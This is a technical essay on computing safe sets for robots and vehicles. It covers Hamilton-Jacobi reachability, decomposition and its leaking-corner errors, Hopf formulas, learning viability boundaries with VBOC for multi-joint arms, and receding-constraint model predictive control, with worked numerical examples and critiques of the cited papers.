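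Suppose the planar quadrotor must avoid a square obstacle. It collides only if its horizontal and vertical positions are both inside the square at the same time, so staying clear in one direction is enough. Both subsystems share the same rotors, but they don't conflict because the rotors can be controlled for whichever subsystem can avoid the obstacle. The value at a given final time is therefore the larger of the two subsystem values, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is exact.

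A disturbance that acts on both subsystems makes the result conservative, because each small computation assumes the worst disturbance for its own subsystem, although the real disturbance can take only one value at a time. In the car example, a disturbance of the turn rate made the recombined unsafe set slightly larger than the true one. Without that disturbance, the two sets matched.

Collisions at any time during the horizon are harder to handle. The simplest approach is to compute a tube for each subsystem and count a state as unsafe if it lies in both tubes. This can be too cautious, because the tubes do not record when each coordinate was inside its interval. For example, a quadrotor that passes under the obstacle and later climbs beside it may count as unsafe.

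Chen and colleagues instead recombine the sets for each moment separately and then take their union over all moments. They state that this gives the full tube as long as none of the sets is empty, but that condition is too weak. A cart that can only move forwards, at 1 to 2 m/s, with a post 0.1 metres thick one metre ahead, shows why. The cart is bound to reach the post within a second, but it arrives half a second earlier at its highest speed than at its lowest. There is therefore no single moment at which every control puts it inside the post, and the union leaves out this starting state. The union still leaves it out if everything beyond 10 metres also counts as failure, which keeps all the sets non-empty. The method can therefore miss unsafe states when an obstacle is so thin that the controls can vary the arrival time by more than the time needed to cross it.

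### Leaking corners

The most serious errors arise when any of several conditions counts as failure, such as hitting a wall or hitting the floor. The vehicle must then avoid both at once, and if the subsystems share controls, the input that keeps one subsystem safe may differ from the input that keeps another safe.

Consider a vehicle in a plane whose total acceleration is limited to 5 m/s². It is 0.4 metres from a wall and 0.4 metres from the floor, and it approaches each at 1.9 m/s. Either subsystem alone can brake at 5 m/s² and stop after 0.36 metres, so the recombined value is positive. But if the vehicle brakes equally in both directions, it has only 3.5 m/s² for each and needs 0.51 metres to stop. No other division of the braking works, so a crash is unavoidable. The state is false-safe because the recombined set contains it anyway.

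*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, presented at a control conference in December 2025) studies these errors, which specialists call leaking corners. A conflict matters only where both subsystems are about equally close to failure, so the method marks the states where the two subsystem values differ by less than a threshold. It recomputes V there with the full dynamics, then extends the recomputation to neighbouring points until the values stop changing.

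The test used a planar quadrotor with a wall and a floor, on a grid with 21 points per axis, or 86 million points in total. After a single step of 0.02 seconds, 3.9 million points had wrong values, and the repair corrected all of them. The subsystems took 2.4 seconds to solve and the repair took 47 seconds. For a horizon of 0.1 seconds, these times rose to 12 and 251 seconds. The repair ran as unparallelised Python code, so it could be made much faster. But even at the highest speed on the grid, the quadrotor moves only 0.2 metres in 0.1 seconds, less than the spacing between grid points.

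A smaller test suggests that longer horizons will reduce the benefit. On a two-dimensional grid, the repaired computation took one-sixteenth as long as a direct one after one step, but half as long after ten, because the region with wrong values had grown from 200 points to 1,344.

### What couples the joints of an arm

An arm's joint limits are also separate failure conditions, but each joint has its own motor, so a conflict over controls need not arise. The obstacle to splitting is in the dynamics. Solving the arm's equation of motion from the first section for the accelerations, with the velocity-dependent terms written as C(q, q̇)q̇ and the motor torques as τ, gives

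q̈ = M(q)⁻¹ (τ − C(q, q̇)q̇ − g(q)).

Take an arm with two weightless links, each one metre long, and a mass of 1 kg at the elbow and another at the tip. Let q₁ be the shoulder's angle from the horizontal and q₂ the elbow's bend, and write c and s for the cosine and sine of q₂. Then

q̈₁ = [b₁ − (1 + c) b₂] / (1 + s²)
q̈₂ = [(3 + 2c) b₂ − (1 + c) b₁] / (1 + s²)

with

b₁ = τ₁ + s(2q̇₁q̇₂ + q̇₂²) − 9.81 [2 cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂)]
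b₂ = τ₂ − s q̇₁² − 9.81 cos(q₁ + q₂).

Each joint's acceleration depends on both angles, both velocities and both torques. A self-contained subsystem that includes the shoulder's velocity must therefore include all four state variables. In the quadrotor model, by contrast, the position px does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation, and the tilt in one direction affects only the velocity in that direction.

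The joints are strongly coupled. With the elbow straight, a torque of 1 N·m at the elbow accelerates the elbow at 5 rad/s² and the shoulder at 2 rad/s² in the opposite direction. With the elbow at a right angle, these accelerations fall to 1.5 and 0.5 rad/s². With the arm folded back on itself, the same torque does not accelerate the shoulder. High gear ratios weaken the coupling because they add a large constant inertia to each joint, but arms built to be light and responsive often have low ratios.

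### Treating the coupling as a disturbance

In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) propose a way to split coupled systems. Where one subsystem's equations contain a variable from another, they replace that variable with a disturbance that can take any value in the variable's range. A controller that succeeds against every such disturbance also succeeds against the variable's real values, so the result is conservative. With k grid points per axis, the computation falls from kⁿ to k raised to the number of variables in the largest subsystem. The near-hover quadrotor could be split this way into five subsystems of two variables each. They recommend the method for lightly coupled systems.

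The two-joint arm shows what happens when the coupling is strong. Suppose the arm moves in a horizontal plane, so gravity has no effect, and its motors can deliver 35 N·m at the shoulder and 15 N·m at the elbow. A shoulder subsystem has to treat the elbow's angle, velocity and torque as disturbances. If the shoulder is turning towards its stop at 2 rad/s with its motor braking fully, the disturbance can set the elbow's bend to 37 degrees, its velocity to 2 rad/s and its torque to −15 N·m. The shoulder then accelerates towards the stop at 2.6 rad/s². Because the shoulder cannot slow down under this disturbance, the computation classifies the state as unsafe however far away the stop is, provided the horizon is long enough.

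The result is so pessimistic because the disturbance controls the arm's own elbow motor and can also hold the elbow at one angle while giving it a velocity. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin reduce the pessimism by dividing the disturbance's range into sections and solving a separate problem for each. In a four-variable aircraft example, they used up to 32 sections for each coupling variable. But each problem covers only motions that stay within its section, so smaller sections do not always help. If there are as many sections as grid points, the total number of points equals that of the full grid.

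A controller that coordinates the motors loses less. In computed-torque control, it chooses the desired accelerations a and applies τ = M(q)a + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q), which cancels the coupling and leaves q̈ = a. Each joint then behaves like the single joint in the first section. The coupling still affects the torque limits' effect on motion, because the acceleration the motors can deliver depends on the state of the whole arm. As long as neither joint exceeds 2 rad/s, the example arm's motors can always deliver any pair of accelerations up to 4.3 rad/s². At 0.4 rad from a stop, this makes 1.86 rad/s a safe speed for either joint. However, the controller must assume 4.3 rad/s² everywhere, although the shoulder motor can brake at 35 rad/s² when the arm is folded.

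So if joint limits are the only way to fail, an arm can be split, though the resulting safe set is smaller. This no longer works with obstacles. A post within reach rules out certain combinations of shoulder and elbow angles, and a subsystem that contains only one of those angles cannot represent them. One could cover the forbidden combinations with boxes, each of which the arm can avoid by moving a single joint out of that box's range. However, avoiding one box may require the opposite motion from avoiding the next, which is the leaking-corner problem again. For a three-joint arm among obstacles, all six variables generally have to stay together.

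### Computing the value one state at a time

Hopf formulas avoid the grid in a different way. They give V at a single state as the solution of an optimisation problem, so a controller can compute the value where the robot is and nowhere else. They require linear dynamics and a convex margin function ℓ, such as the signed distance to a convex failure set. For a horizon of t seconds, the formula for avoiding failure is

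V(x, t) = max over p of { p·z − ℓ*(p) + ∫₀ᵗ max over u, min over d, of p·b(s, u, d) ds }.

Here z is the state the system would reach after t seconds with no inputs, and b(s, u, d) is the rate at which inputs applied at time s change the final state. The function ℓ*(p) is the largest value of p·y − ℓ(y) over all states y. The vector p has one entry per state variable and serves as the gradient of V.

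For the single joint, ℓ is the remaining angle r, so only one p is possible. Without braking, the remaining angle after time t would be r − vt. Full braking adds at²/2, so V = r − vt + at²/2. With r = 0.4 rad, v = 2 rad/s, a = 5 rad/s² and t = 0.4 seconds, V = 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0, the value the grid solver approached after 40 steps.

An optimisation over p has only one unknown per state variable. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) reports that earlier researchers solved linear systems with up to 4,096 dimensions in this way. When there is a disturbance and the task is to avoid failure, the formula may underestimate the true value, which is an error on the safe side.

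Their own contribution is to extend the guarantee to nonlinear systems. They replace the dynamics f with a linear model and add an error ε:

ẋ = (linear model) + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ.

The bound δ is the largest difference between the model and the true dynamics over all states that could occur on the way to the failure set. Methods that enclose all possible motions in simple shapes can find these states, and they scale to more than 100 dimensions. At every instant, an opponent then chooses the model error ε, within the bound δ, along with the disturbance. Since this opponent could always choose the true error, a controller that beats it also succeeds under the true dynamics. The resulting value is proven never to exceed the true V.

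They demonstrate the method on a two-variable oscillator, where they can compare it with a grid solution, and on a five-car pursuit game with 15 state variables. For the oscillator, the sets are visibly more conservative than the exact ones, but much less conservative than those from the enclosing shapes alone.

The method is more conservative when the dynamics are more nonlinear over the horizon. Suppose the elbow of the two-joint arm can bend anywhere between 0 and 90 degrees. A linear model must use one fixed matrix in place of M(q)⁻¹. If it uses the average of the matrices at 0 and 90 degrees, the error reaches at least 56 rad/s², while the model's motors can brake the shoulder at only 45 rad/s². In the simplest version of the method, the error may act in any direction, so the opponent can overpower the shoulder motor and the guarantee is lost. If the elbow moves only 0.2 rad from straight,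 the mass matrix contributes less than 4 rad/s² of error. The method therefore suits short horizons, but a safe set for an arm needs a horizon long enough for the arm to come to rest.

One way to reduce the error is to add variables that make the system's motion closer to linear, as in Koopman theory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that combining this approach with the Hopf formula has produced solutions in up to 10 dimensions. In *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024) extend the treatment of error as an opponent to models with additional variables. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) develops a Koopman version of the Hopf formula for games with a disturbance.

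Hopf methods also provide less than a safety filter needs. The game in the linear-envelopes paper depends only on the state at the end of the horizon, so it yields a backward reachable set instead of a tube. A filter could evaluate the formula for many end times and take the smallest value. This gives the exact answer for the single joint, but in general it can miss states from which every control leads to failure at a time that depends on the control, as with the cart in front of the post.

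## A three-joint arm: learning the boundary of the safe set

The six state variables of a three-joint arm generally have to be analysed together, but the arm's safe set can be found without a grid over all of them. For each position of the arm and direction of joint motion, it is enough to find the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. No formula like the single joint's √(2ar) gives this speed for three coupled joints, but an optimisation program can find it for one position and direction at a time, and a neural network can learn to interpolate between the results. La Rocca and colleagues call this method Viability-Boundary Optimal Control (VBOC). They tested it in simulation on pendulums with one, two and three links and a motor at every joint. The three-link pendulum is a three-joint arm that moves in a plane.

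### Finding the highest safe speed

The method divides time into N short steps. The state xᵢ contains the joint angles qᵢ and velocities q̇ᵢ at step i, and the torques uᵢ take the arm to the next state, f(xᵢ, uᵢ). The user picks the starting angles q_init and a direction e, a vector of length one with an entry for each joint. For example, e = (1, 0, 0) means that only the first joint is moving. The program then solves an optimal control problem, an optimisation over a whole trajectory:

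maximise e · q̇₀ over all states x₀, …, x_N and torques u₀, …, u_{N−1}, subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) at every step
- all angles, velocities and torques within their limits
- q₀ = q_init
- (I − eeᵀ) q̇₀ = 0
- x_N = x_{N−1}

The matrix I − eeᵀ removes the part of the initial velocity along e. The rest must be zero, so the velocity is a multiple of e, and the objective is the speed in that direction. The last constraint makes the final two states identical, so the arm ends at rest in a position its motors can hold. It can stay there indefinitely, so every state on the trajectory is safe.

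For the single joint at 0.4 rad from its stop, with a maximum braking rate of 5 rad/s², the solution is to start at 2 rad/s and brake fully for 0.4 seconds. If the N steps covered only 0.2 seconds, the joint would have to come to rest within that time, and the program would return 1 rad/s. Too short a horizon therefore gives too low a speed. La Rocca and colleagues begin with 100 steps and lengthen the horizon until the speed stops rising.

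They also assume that an arm can respect its limits forever only if it can reach a resting state. In their 2026 paper, Lunardi and colleagues point out that this does not always hold, since an arm could keep moving within its limits without ever settling. When it does not hold, the states from which the arm can reach rest form a smaller set than the viability kernel, but that set is still control invariant.

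### Why the solution starts on the boundary

Optimisation programs usually find a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. La Rocca and colleagues prove that even if a solution is only locally optimal, its initial state lies on the boundary of the viability kernel.

If the horizon is long enough, the optimal initial state is on the edge of the kernel. If it were strictly inside, the arm could start from the same angles, in the same direction, at a slightly higher speed, and still be inside. From there it could reach a resting state. The faster start would then satisfy every constraint and give a better objective, so the original solution would not have been optimal. If a slightly higher speed would break a velocity limit at once, the initial state is on the edge of the permitted states, and therefore also on the edge of the kernel.

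The proof has a gap when the arm can stop in several ways. It shows that the faster start has some safe trajectory, but that trajectory may be unlike the one the program found. Suppose an arm is heading for a post and can pass it on the left at up to 1.5 rad/s or on the right at up to 2 rad/s. A program that begins with a left-hand trajectory may settle on 1.5 rad/s, because no small change to that trajectory permits a higher speed. The state it returns is then inside the kernel rather than on its boundary, since the arm could start faster and pass on the right. The lemma therefore holds if "locally optimal" means that no nearby initial state is better, which is a stronger condition than a solver checks. The error is at least on the safe side, because the speed found is too low.

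One solution can supply many points on the boundary. Suppose a second trajectory starts slightly faster than the optimal one, just outside the kernel, and receives the same torques. If the optimal trajectory moved into the interior of the kernel, a second trajectory that started close enough to it would enter the kernel too. But no trajectory can enter the kernel from outside without first violating a limit. The optimal trajectory therefore stays on the boundary for as long as the second one stays within the limits. For the single joint, every state on the way to the stop satisfies v = √(2ar).

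The argument no longer applies once the twin leaves the permitted range, for instance while the arm is moving at its maximum velocity. La Rocca and colleagues then take the first state after the trajectory leaves the limit and solve a new problem with that state's angles and direction. If the new maximum equals the arm's current speed, the state is on the boundary. If the new maximum is higher, the new trajectory replaces the rest of the old one.

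These extra points take little computation, but a disproportionate number are slow states because every trajectory ends at rest. To get more fast states, La Rocca and colleagues start one randomly chosen joint at one of its stops, moving away from it, so that the joint has its full range in which to brake. They choose the other angles and the direction at random.

### Why any slower speed is safe too

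A single maximum speed describes the safe set only if the arm is also safe at every lower speed in the same direction. The proof that these lower speeds are safe relies on a property described in *Dynamic Scaling of Manipulator Trajectories* (Hollerbach, 1983), that the torques for a slowed-down motion follow directly from those for the original. Hollerbach used this property to check whether an arm's motors can carry out a planned motion and, if they can't, to work out how to change the motion's speed.

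Let q(t) be a safe trajectory with torques u(t). Play it back at a fraction λ of its speed, between 0 and 1, so that the new trajectory is q(λt). The arm passes through the same positions, its velocities are multiplied by λ, and its accelerations are multiplied by λ². The Coriolis and centrifugal terms contain products of two velocities, so they also shrink by λ². Gravity depends only on position and does not shrink. With the arm's equation of motion from the first section, the torque at each position becomes

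λ² (M(q)q̈ + q̇ᵀC(q)q̇) + g(q) = λ²u + (1 − λ²) g(q).

This is a weighted average of the original torque u and the torque g(q) that holds the arm still against gravity. At half speed, u has a weight of one quarter and g(q) has a weight of three quarters. If both torques are within the motor limits, so is any weighted average of them. The slower trajectory also respects the angle and velocity limits, so its initial state is safe.

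The proof uses the assumption that the motors can hold the arm still in every permitted position. For example, a single one-metre link with a 1 kg mass at its end takes 9.81 N·m to hold horizontal. A motor limited to 8 N·m cannot do this, but it can hold the link at about 35 degrees or more above the horizontal. If the link passes the horizontal at 1.5 rad/s on its way up, it can reach that region and stop there. At 1 rad/s it slows down, reverses and falls onto its lower stop, 20 degrees below the horizontal. Only the faster state is safe, so a maximum speed does not describe this link's safe set. An arm that meets the assumption when empty may not meet it with a heavy payload.

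The same assumption largely explains why VBOC needs a fully actuated robot, one with a motor for every joint, since a joint without a motor generally cannot hold its position against gravity. The boundary proof does not require full actuation, and La Rocca and colleagues note that many of their theoretical results apply to any smooth system. Static obstacles do not affect the time-scaling argument, because the slower arm follows the same path.

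### From a classifier to a speed limit

A more familiar way to learn a safe set is to train a classifier, a network that labels each state safe or unsafe. The training labels can come from a similar optimal control problem with the whole initial state fixed. If the solver finds a trajectory from that state that ends at rest, the state is safe. If it finds none, the state is usually labeled unsafe, although the solver may have failed for numerical reasons.

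Most randomly chosen states are far from the boundary and teach a classifier little. Active learning chooses more useful ones. Chakrabarty, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, describe a version that begins with a few labelled states and a large pool of unlabelled ones. From the labelled states, it trains a classifier that gives each state a probability p of being safe. The information expected from labelling a state is its entropy,

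−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is largest at p = ½. The algorithm labels a batch of the most uncertain states, retrains the classifier and repeats. For the single joint at 0.4 rad, it would soon stop asking about 0.5 or 5 rad/s and concentrate on speeds near 2. An optional second term discourages it from choosing states that duplicate one another. Finding the best possible batch is computationally intractable, but Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that choosing states greedily, one at a time, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best batch's score. The labels can also come from simulations or physical experiments, so the method does not require a model of the robot in equations.

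VBOC uses regression, which predicts a number, instead of classification. Its network φ takes the joint angles and the direction of motion and returns the maximum safe speed. If the three joints are turning at 1, 2 and 2 rad/s, the overall speed is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 rad/s and the direction is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The state counts as safe if φ returns at least 3 rad/s for the current joint angles and this direction. An arm at rest has no direction of motion, but it is safe in any permitted position if its motors can hold it there.

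This representation needs no unsafe examples, so a failed optimisation cannot put a wrong label into the training data. It also has five dimensions instead of six, because a direction in three-dimensional space adds only two independent numbers to the three angles. With 20 values for each dimension, there are 3.2 million combinations instead of 64 million.

### The comparison on one, two and three joints

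La Rocca and colleagues compared VBOC with active learning and with a Hamilton-Jacobi method that also uses a neural network. They ran all three on a desktop computer, solving up to 30 optimal control problems in parallel. To measure accuracy, they drew random joint angles and directions of motion, computed the maximum safe speed for each by solving the VBOC problem, and compared it with the speed each network implied. For the classifiers, they found the implied speed by searching along the direction of motion for the speed at which the label changed. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference.

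| Joints | State variables | Samples for Hamilton-Jacobi method | VBOC error (rad/s) | Active learning error (rad/s) | Hamilton-Jacobi error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100² = 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 20⁴ = 160,000 | 0.078 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 12⁶ ≈ 3.0 million | 0.175 | 0.369 | 4.0 |

With one joint, VBOC needed only two trajectories, one starting from each end of the joint's range, because together they trace the whole boundary. It took 13 seconds, compared with 22 for active learning and 117 for the Hamilton-Jacobi method. In the two-joint test, VBOC had a lower average error than either of the other methods, and fewer errors above any given size. With three joints, the Hamilton-Jacobi method reached a six-hour limit with an error of 4.0 rad/s. That is twice the maximum safe speed of the single joint at 0.4 rad from its stop, so the result is unusable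 as a safe set.

Active learning's error was 2.3 times VBOC's with one joint, 3.4 times with two and 2.1 times with three, consistent with the abstract's claim that VBOC is more than twice as accurate for the same computing time. The advantage did not grow steadily with the number of joints, though one might expect it to because VBOC learns only the boundary. However, the computing time allowed also differed between the tests.

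The abstract also gives a sixfold speed-up at equal accuracy, which is lower than the three-joint result. In that test, active learning took six hours to reach an accuracy that VBOC reached in under thirty minutes, a speed-up of more than twelve times. An earlier version of the paper, which used a four-hour limit, also gave six times in its abstract. In its three-joint test, VBOC matched four hours of active learning in under thirty minutes, more than eight times as fast. Six is therefore a conservative figure for three joints. The larger ratios depend on when the experimenters stopped active learning, since a method whose error is barely falling takes a long time to make its last small improvement.

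The test favours VBOC in one respect. The reference speeds come from the same optimisation problem as VBOC's training data, so if the solver returns a speed that is too low, the training and test data share the error. The test would then penalise a classifier that correctly gave a higher speed.

### What the Hamilton-Jacobi run tested

La Rocca and colleagues obtained the figures in the last column by adapting a method from *Recursive Regression with Neural Networks* (Rúbies Royo and Tomlin, 2016), not by using a level-set solver like those described earlier. The 2016 method stores the value function V in a neural network and trains it on targets that the network itself produces.

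The method draws random states x and times t. For each, it uses the network's gradient to find the best control and the worst disturbance, then simulates the motion for a short interval Δt to reach a state x′. The target for the value at the earlier time, t − Δt, is the smaller of V(x, t) and V(x′, t), both computed with the current network. The method trains the network towards these targets for 1,000 steps, then discards them and computes new ones. The correct values are known only for the end of the horizon, and they have to spread backwards in time through many rounds of training.

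Each round starts from the previous network, so errors can build up, and La Rocca and colleagues attribute the poor results to this. If every round added an error of 0.01 rad/s in the same direction to the boundary of the safe set, the boundary would be off by 2 rad/s after 200 rounds. A level-set solver also computes each step from its previous values, but it stores a separate number at each grid point and does not have to refit one function to all of them after every step.

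The method can work on a problem with six variables. Rúbies Royo and Tomlin tested it on a chase between two vehicles, each with two position coordinates and a heading. The average error in V, which is a distance, was about 0.09, compared with a capture distance of 1. Eight simultaneous training runs took 1 hour and 50 minutes in all. However, the horizon was only one second, and the outcome depends on just three quantities, the two coordinates of relative position and the relative heading, which let them check the result against a three-dimensional grid solution.

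La Rocca and colleagues also made changes to the method that may have reduced its accuracy. Rúbies Royo and Tomlin write the value function as V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + t·n(x, t), where ℓ is the margin, n is the network's output and t is zero at the end of the horizon. V is therefore exact at t = 0 whatever the network's output. La Rocca and colleagues left out time because they wanted the safe set for an unlimited horizon, so their version lacks this exact starting value. Their network was also a classifier, which does not measure how far a state is from failure. In the two-joint test they gave it 100 neurons instead of the 300 used for the other methods, because a larger network slowed down the many small optimisation problems that contain it.

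Rúbies Royo and Tomlin treated solutions from a level-set toolbox, with about 51 points per axis, as the accurate reference, and they did not present their method as a replacement for grids in low dimensions. They wrote that grid solvers typically need seconds or minutes for problems with two or three variables, whereas training their networks took 7 minutes for two variables and 41 for three. They called the lack of theoretical guarantees a drawback, particularly because they intended the method for safety analysis.

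A comparison with a well-tuned grid solver would have used a program such as Bui and colleagues' OptimizedDP library or another that Weekly and Bayen list as current, such as the Python library hj_reachability or a C++ and GPU version of the older MATLAB code. For two joints, such a program might well have been faster than VBOC. Weekly and Bayen's four-variable run with 51 points per axis would take under half a minute even if an arm's dynamics made it a hundred times slower.

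It is harder to guess how accurate a level-set solver would have been for three joints. In the single-joint example of the second section, a simple grid scheme was off by about 1 rad/s with 12 points per axis and by 0.33 rad/s with 31. Those errors are for one state of one joint, and a more accurate scheme would do better. Judging by these errors, a level-set solver would probably have come much closer than 4.0 rad/s, though perhaps not as close as VBOC's 0.175. The failed run is evidence that this way of training a network on its own output works badly for an arm, but not that a grid solver cannot handle six variables.

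### What an error of 0.175 rad/s means in use

For a safety filter, overestimating the safe speed is far worse than underestimating it, but a root-mean-square error weights both equally. Suppose the network allows the single joint 2.175 rad/s at 0.4 rad from its stop, where the true limit is 2 rad/s. The estimate is only 9 per cent too high, but a joint moving at that speed is in a false-safe state and hits the stop at about 0.85 rad/s even under full braking.

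The usual remedy is to reduce the network's answer by a fixed percentage. If the true limit is 2 rad/s, a 10 per cent reduction covers overestimates of up to 0.22 rad/s, slightly more than the typical error with three joints. The margin shrinks with the limit, so close to a stop, where the true limit may be 0.5 rad/s, it covers only 0.06 rad/s. In their 2026 work on a larger arm, Lunardi and colleagues found that their network's errors were larger at speeds near zero, because their modified sampling method produced mostly fast states. They therefore duplicated the slower states in the training data. La Rocca and colleagues suggest building known facts into the network, such as that a joint at its stop has no safe speed towards it.

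A margin does not remove the problem. Lunardi and colleagues (2023) simulated a three-joint arm with a VBOC safe set, and their best controller still violated a constraint in 5 of 100 runs with a 2 per cent margin and in 3 of 100 with a 10 per cent margin.

With three joints, the network's error on its training data was about half its error on new states. In the earlier version of the paper, the two errors were 0.083 and 0.193 rad/s after four hours. With two joints they were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.119 rad/s. The three-joint network fit its examples well but was less accurate between them, which points more to a shortage of examples than to a network that was too small. La Rocca and colleagues expect longer runs or larger networks to help. Two extra hours lowered the error on new states only from 0.193 to 0.175 rad/s, assuming the two versions of the paper used otherwise similar settings.

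The error also measures only how well the network reproduces an idealised model, one with no disturbances and with motors that deliver exactly the commanded torque. The weaker motor in the first section, for instance, lowers the single joint's true limit at 0.4 rad by 0.21 rad/s, which is more than the typical error of the three-joint network. An engineer could leave a margin by running VBOC with torque limits below the real ones, but the proofs do not establish how large a margin a given disturbance requires.

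In all of these tests, the only ways to fail were to exceed the limits on the joints' angles, velocities and torques. La Rocca and colleagues expected that extending the method to obstacles would be easy, and Lunardi and colleagues later did so. Adding joints is harder. Learning only the boundary saves one dimension however many joints the arm has, so a six-joint arm still leaves eleven dimensions. Lunardi and colleagues state that the computation VBOC requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For an arm with four moving joints, they generated 600,000 training points, which took about ten hours on a 32-core machine.

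## A six-joint arm: controlling with a safe set that is only approximate

Unitree's Z1 is a small robot arm with six rotary joints. It weighs 4.1 kg and reaches 740 millimetres, according to Unitree's *Technical parameters*. Its six joints give it twelve state variables, and the computation VBOC needs grows too fast to handle that many. In their 2026 paper, Lunardi and colleagues therefore learned safe sets for only four or five of the joints and built controllers that use those sets. The controllers use model predictive control (MPC), whose usual safety proof requires an exact safe set, but a learned set is always slightly wrong somewhere.

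### Planning a few steps ahead

An MPC controller plans a short trajectory, carries out its first step and then plans again. With the current state x₀ and a horizon of N steps, it solves this problem every time:

minimise the total cost of the trajectory over the controls u₀, …, u_{N−1}, subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) at every step
- all states and controls within their limits
- x_N in a terminal set S

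For an arm, the cost might be the squared distance between the hand and its target, plus a small penalty on effort. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the method to 1963. It had little impact until the 1970s, when engineers began using it in chemical plants, which change slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up.

If the problem has no solution, the controller has no command to send. Recursive feasibility prevents this by guaranteeing that if the problem can be solved now, it can be solved at every later step. The course notes *Recursive feasibility* show how a controller without a terminal set can lose this property. An object starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and both must stay between −1 and 1. In each step, a control u of at most 0.25 in either direction changes the velocity by u and the position by the old velocity plus 0.4u. Under full braking,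 the next three positions are −0.1, 0.55 and 0.95, so a three-step plan exists. One step later, the plan has to include a fourth position, which is 1.1 even under full braking and therefore over the limit. No control could have kept the object within its limits from the starting state, but the three-step horizon was too short to show this.

A longer horizon would have exposed the problem, but for a nonlinear system nobody knows in general how long it must be. The usual remedy is to make the terminal set S control invariant. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives the standard proof for its own version of MPC. Suppose the current plan ends at x_N, inside S. The robot applies u₀ and arrives at x₁. The remaining controls u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead to x_N within all limits, and because S is control invariant, some control then keeps the robot in S for one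 more step. Dropping the old plan's first step and adding this control at the end gives a valid new plan, so the next problem has a solution. The same argument applies at every later step. The paper notes that this does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal.

The arm's resting positions are the easiest control-invariant set to use, but requiring every plan to end at rest makes the arm slow. A larger set is worth learning because it allows plans to end while the arm is still moving.

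### How a small error breaks the proof

The proof requires a suitable last control for every state in S. If the robot has to leave S from even one state, a plan may end at that state, and the next problem may have no solution.

As the first section showed, an error on the cautious side is enough to cause this. Take the single joint again, with a maximum braking rate of 5 rad/s² and a control step of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the speed limit learned by a network is exact except between 0.05 and 0.3 rad from the stop, where it is 10 per cent too low. If the joint is 0.4 rad from the stop and moving towards it at 2 rad/s, one step of full braking brings it to 0.225 rad and 1.5 rad/s. The learned limit there is only 1.35 rad/s, so the joint has left the learned set.

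A safety margin can help because it leaves some braking power in reserve. With all the learned limits reduced by 20 per cent, the joint starts at 1.6 rad/s and has slowed to 1.1 rad/s when it reaches 0.265 rad, which keeps it under the reduced limit of 1.17 rad/s. But the errors of an arm's network vary from state to state, and no one knows in advance how large a margin would cover them all. La Rocca and colleagues acknowledged that MPC with their learned sets could not guarantee recursive feasibility in general.

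Engineers often soften the terminal constraint, letting the last state lie outside S with a large penalty proportional to its distance from S. The controller can then always find a plan, but the plan may end in a state from which failure is unavoidable. In the 2023 tests by Lunardi and colleagues on a simulated three-joint arm, the controller with a soft terminal constraint violated a limit in 31 of 100 runs, as many as with no terminal constraint.

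### Receding-constraint MPC, step by step

If every state in S is truly safe, a plan that passes through S is enough to keep the robot safe for now. Receding-constraint MPC therefore uses a hard constraint to keep one particular planned state in S, and a soft constraint to encourage the last planned state to be in S too. After each control step, the state under the hard constraint is one step closer, so the constraint moves one place towards the start of the plan. When the last planned state is in S, the hard constraint jumps to that state.

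The table follows the joint from the example above with a horizon of three steps. The joint starts 1.225 rad from its stop, moving at 3.5 rad/s. This is exactly the true limit, so it has to brake fully throughout. Each pair gives the remaining angle in rad and the velocity in rad/s.

| Control step | Current state | Planned states | State under the hard constraint | Last planned state in S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
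| 0 | (1.225, 3.5) | (0.9, 3), (0.625, 2.5), (0.4, 2) | (0.4, 2), three steps ahead | yes |
| 1 | (0.9, 3) | (0.625, 2.5), (0.4, 2), (0.225, 1.5) | (0.4, 2), two steps ahead | no |
| 2 | (0.625, 2.5) | (0.4, 2), (0.225, 1.5), (0.1, 1) | (0.4, 2), one step ahead | no |
| 3 | (0.4, 2) | (0.225, 1.5), (0.1, 1), (0.025, 0.5) | (0.4, 2), the current state | yes |

At step 1, an ordinary hard terminal constraint could not be satisfied, but the receding constraint still holds because the plan passes through (0.4, 2). By step 3, the receding constraint has reached the current state and offers no further protection, but the plan ends at (0.025, 0.5), where the network is accurate again. At step 4, the hard constraint applies to that state, two steps ahead.

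This worked because the joint could return to S exactly three steps after (0.4, 2). Lunardi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility if, for a single K no larger than the horizon N, the robot can return to S from every state in S in exactly K steps. Ordinary control invariance is the case K = 1. The penalty on the soft constraint must also be high enough that the controller violates the constraint only when it has no alternative. The joint's learned set does not meet the first condition with a horizon of three steps. From 0.49 rad and 2.21 rad/s, for instance, the joint needs four steps to return to S. If its speed can't exceed 3.5 rad/s, a horizon of six steps is enough, because six steps of full braking slow the joint to at most 0.5 rad/s.

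### The mistake in the earlier proof

The original paper on receding-constraint MPC, which appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, stated a weaker condition. Each state in S had to lead back within N steps, but the number of steps could differ between states. The 2026 paper corrects this condition because the old proof wrongly assumed that the state under the hard constraint stays the same from one plan to the next. The controller can replace it with any other state in S.

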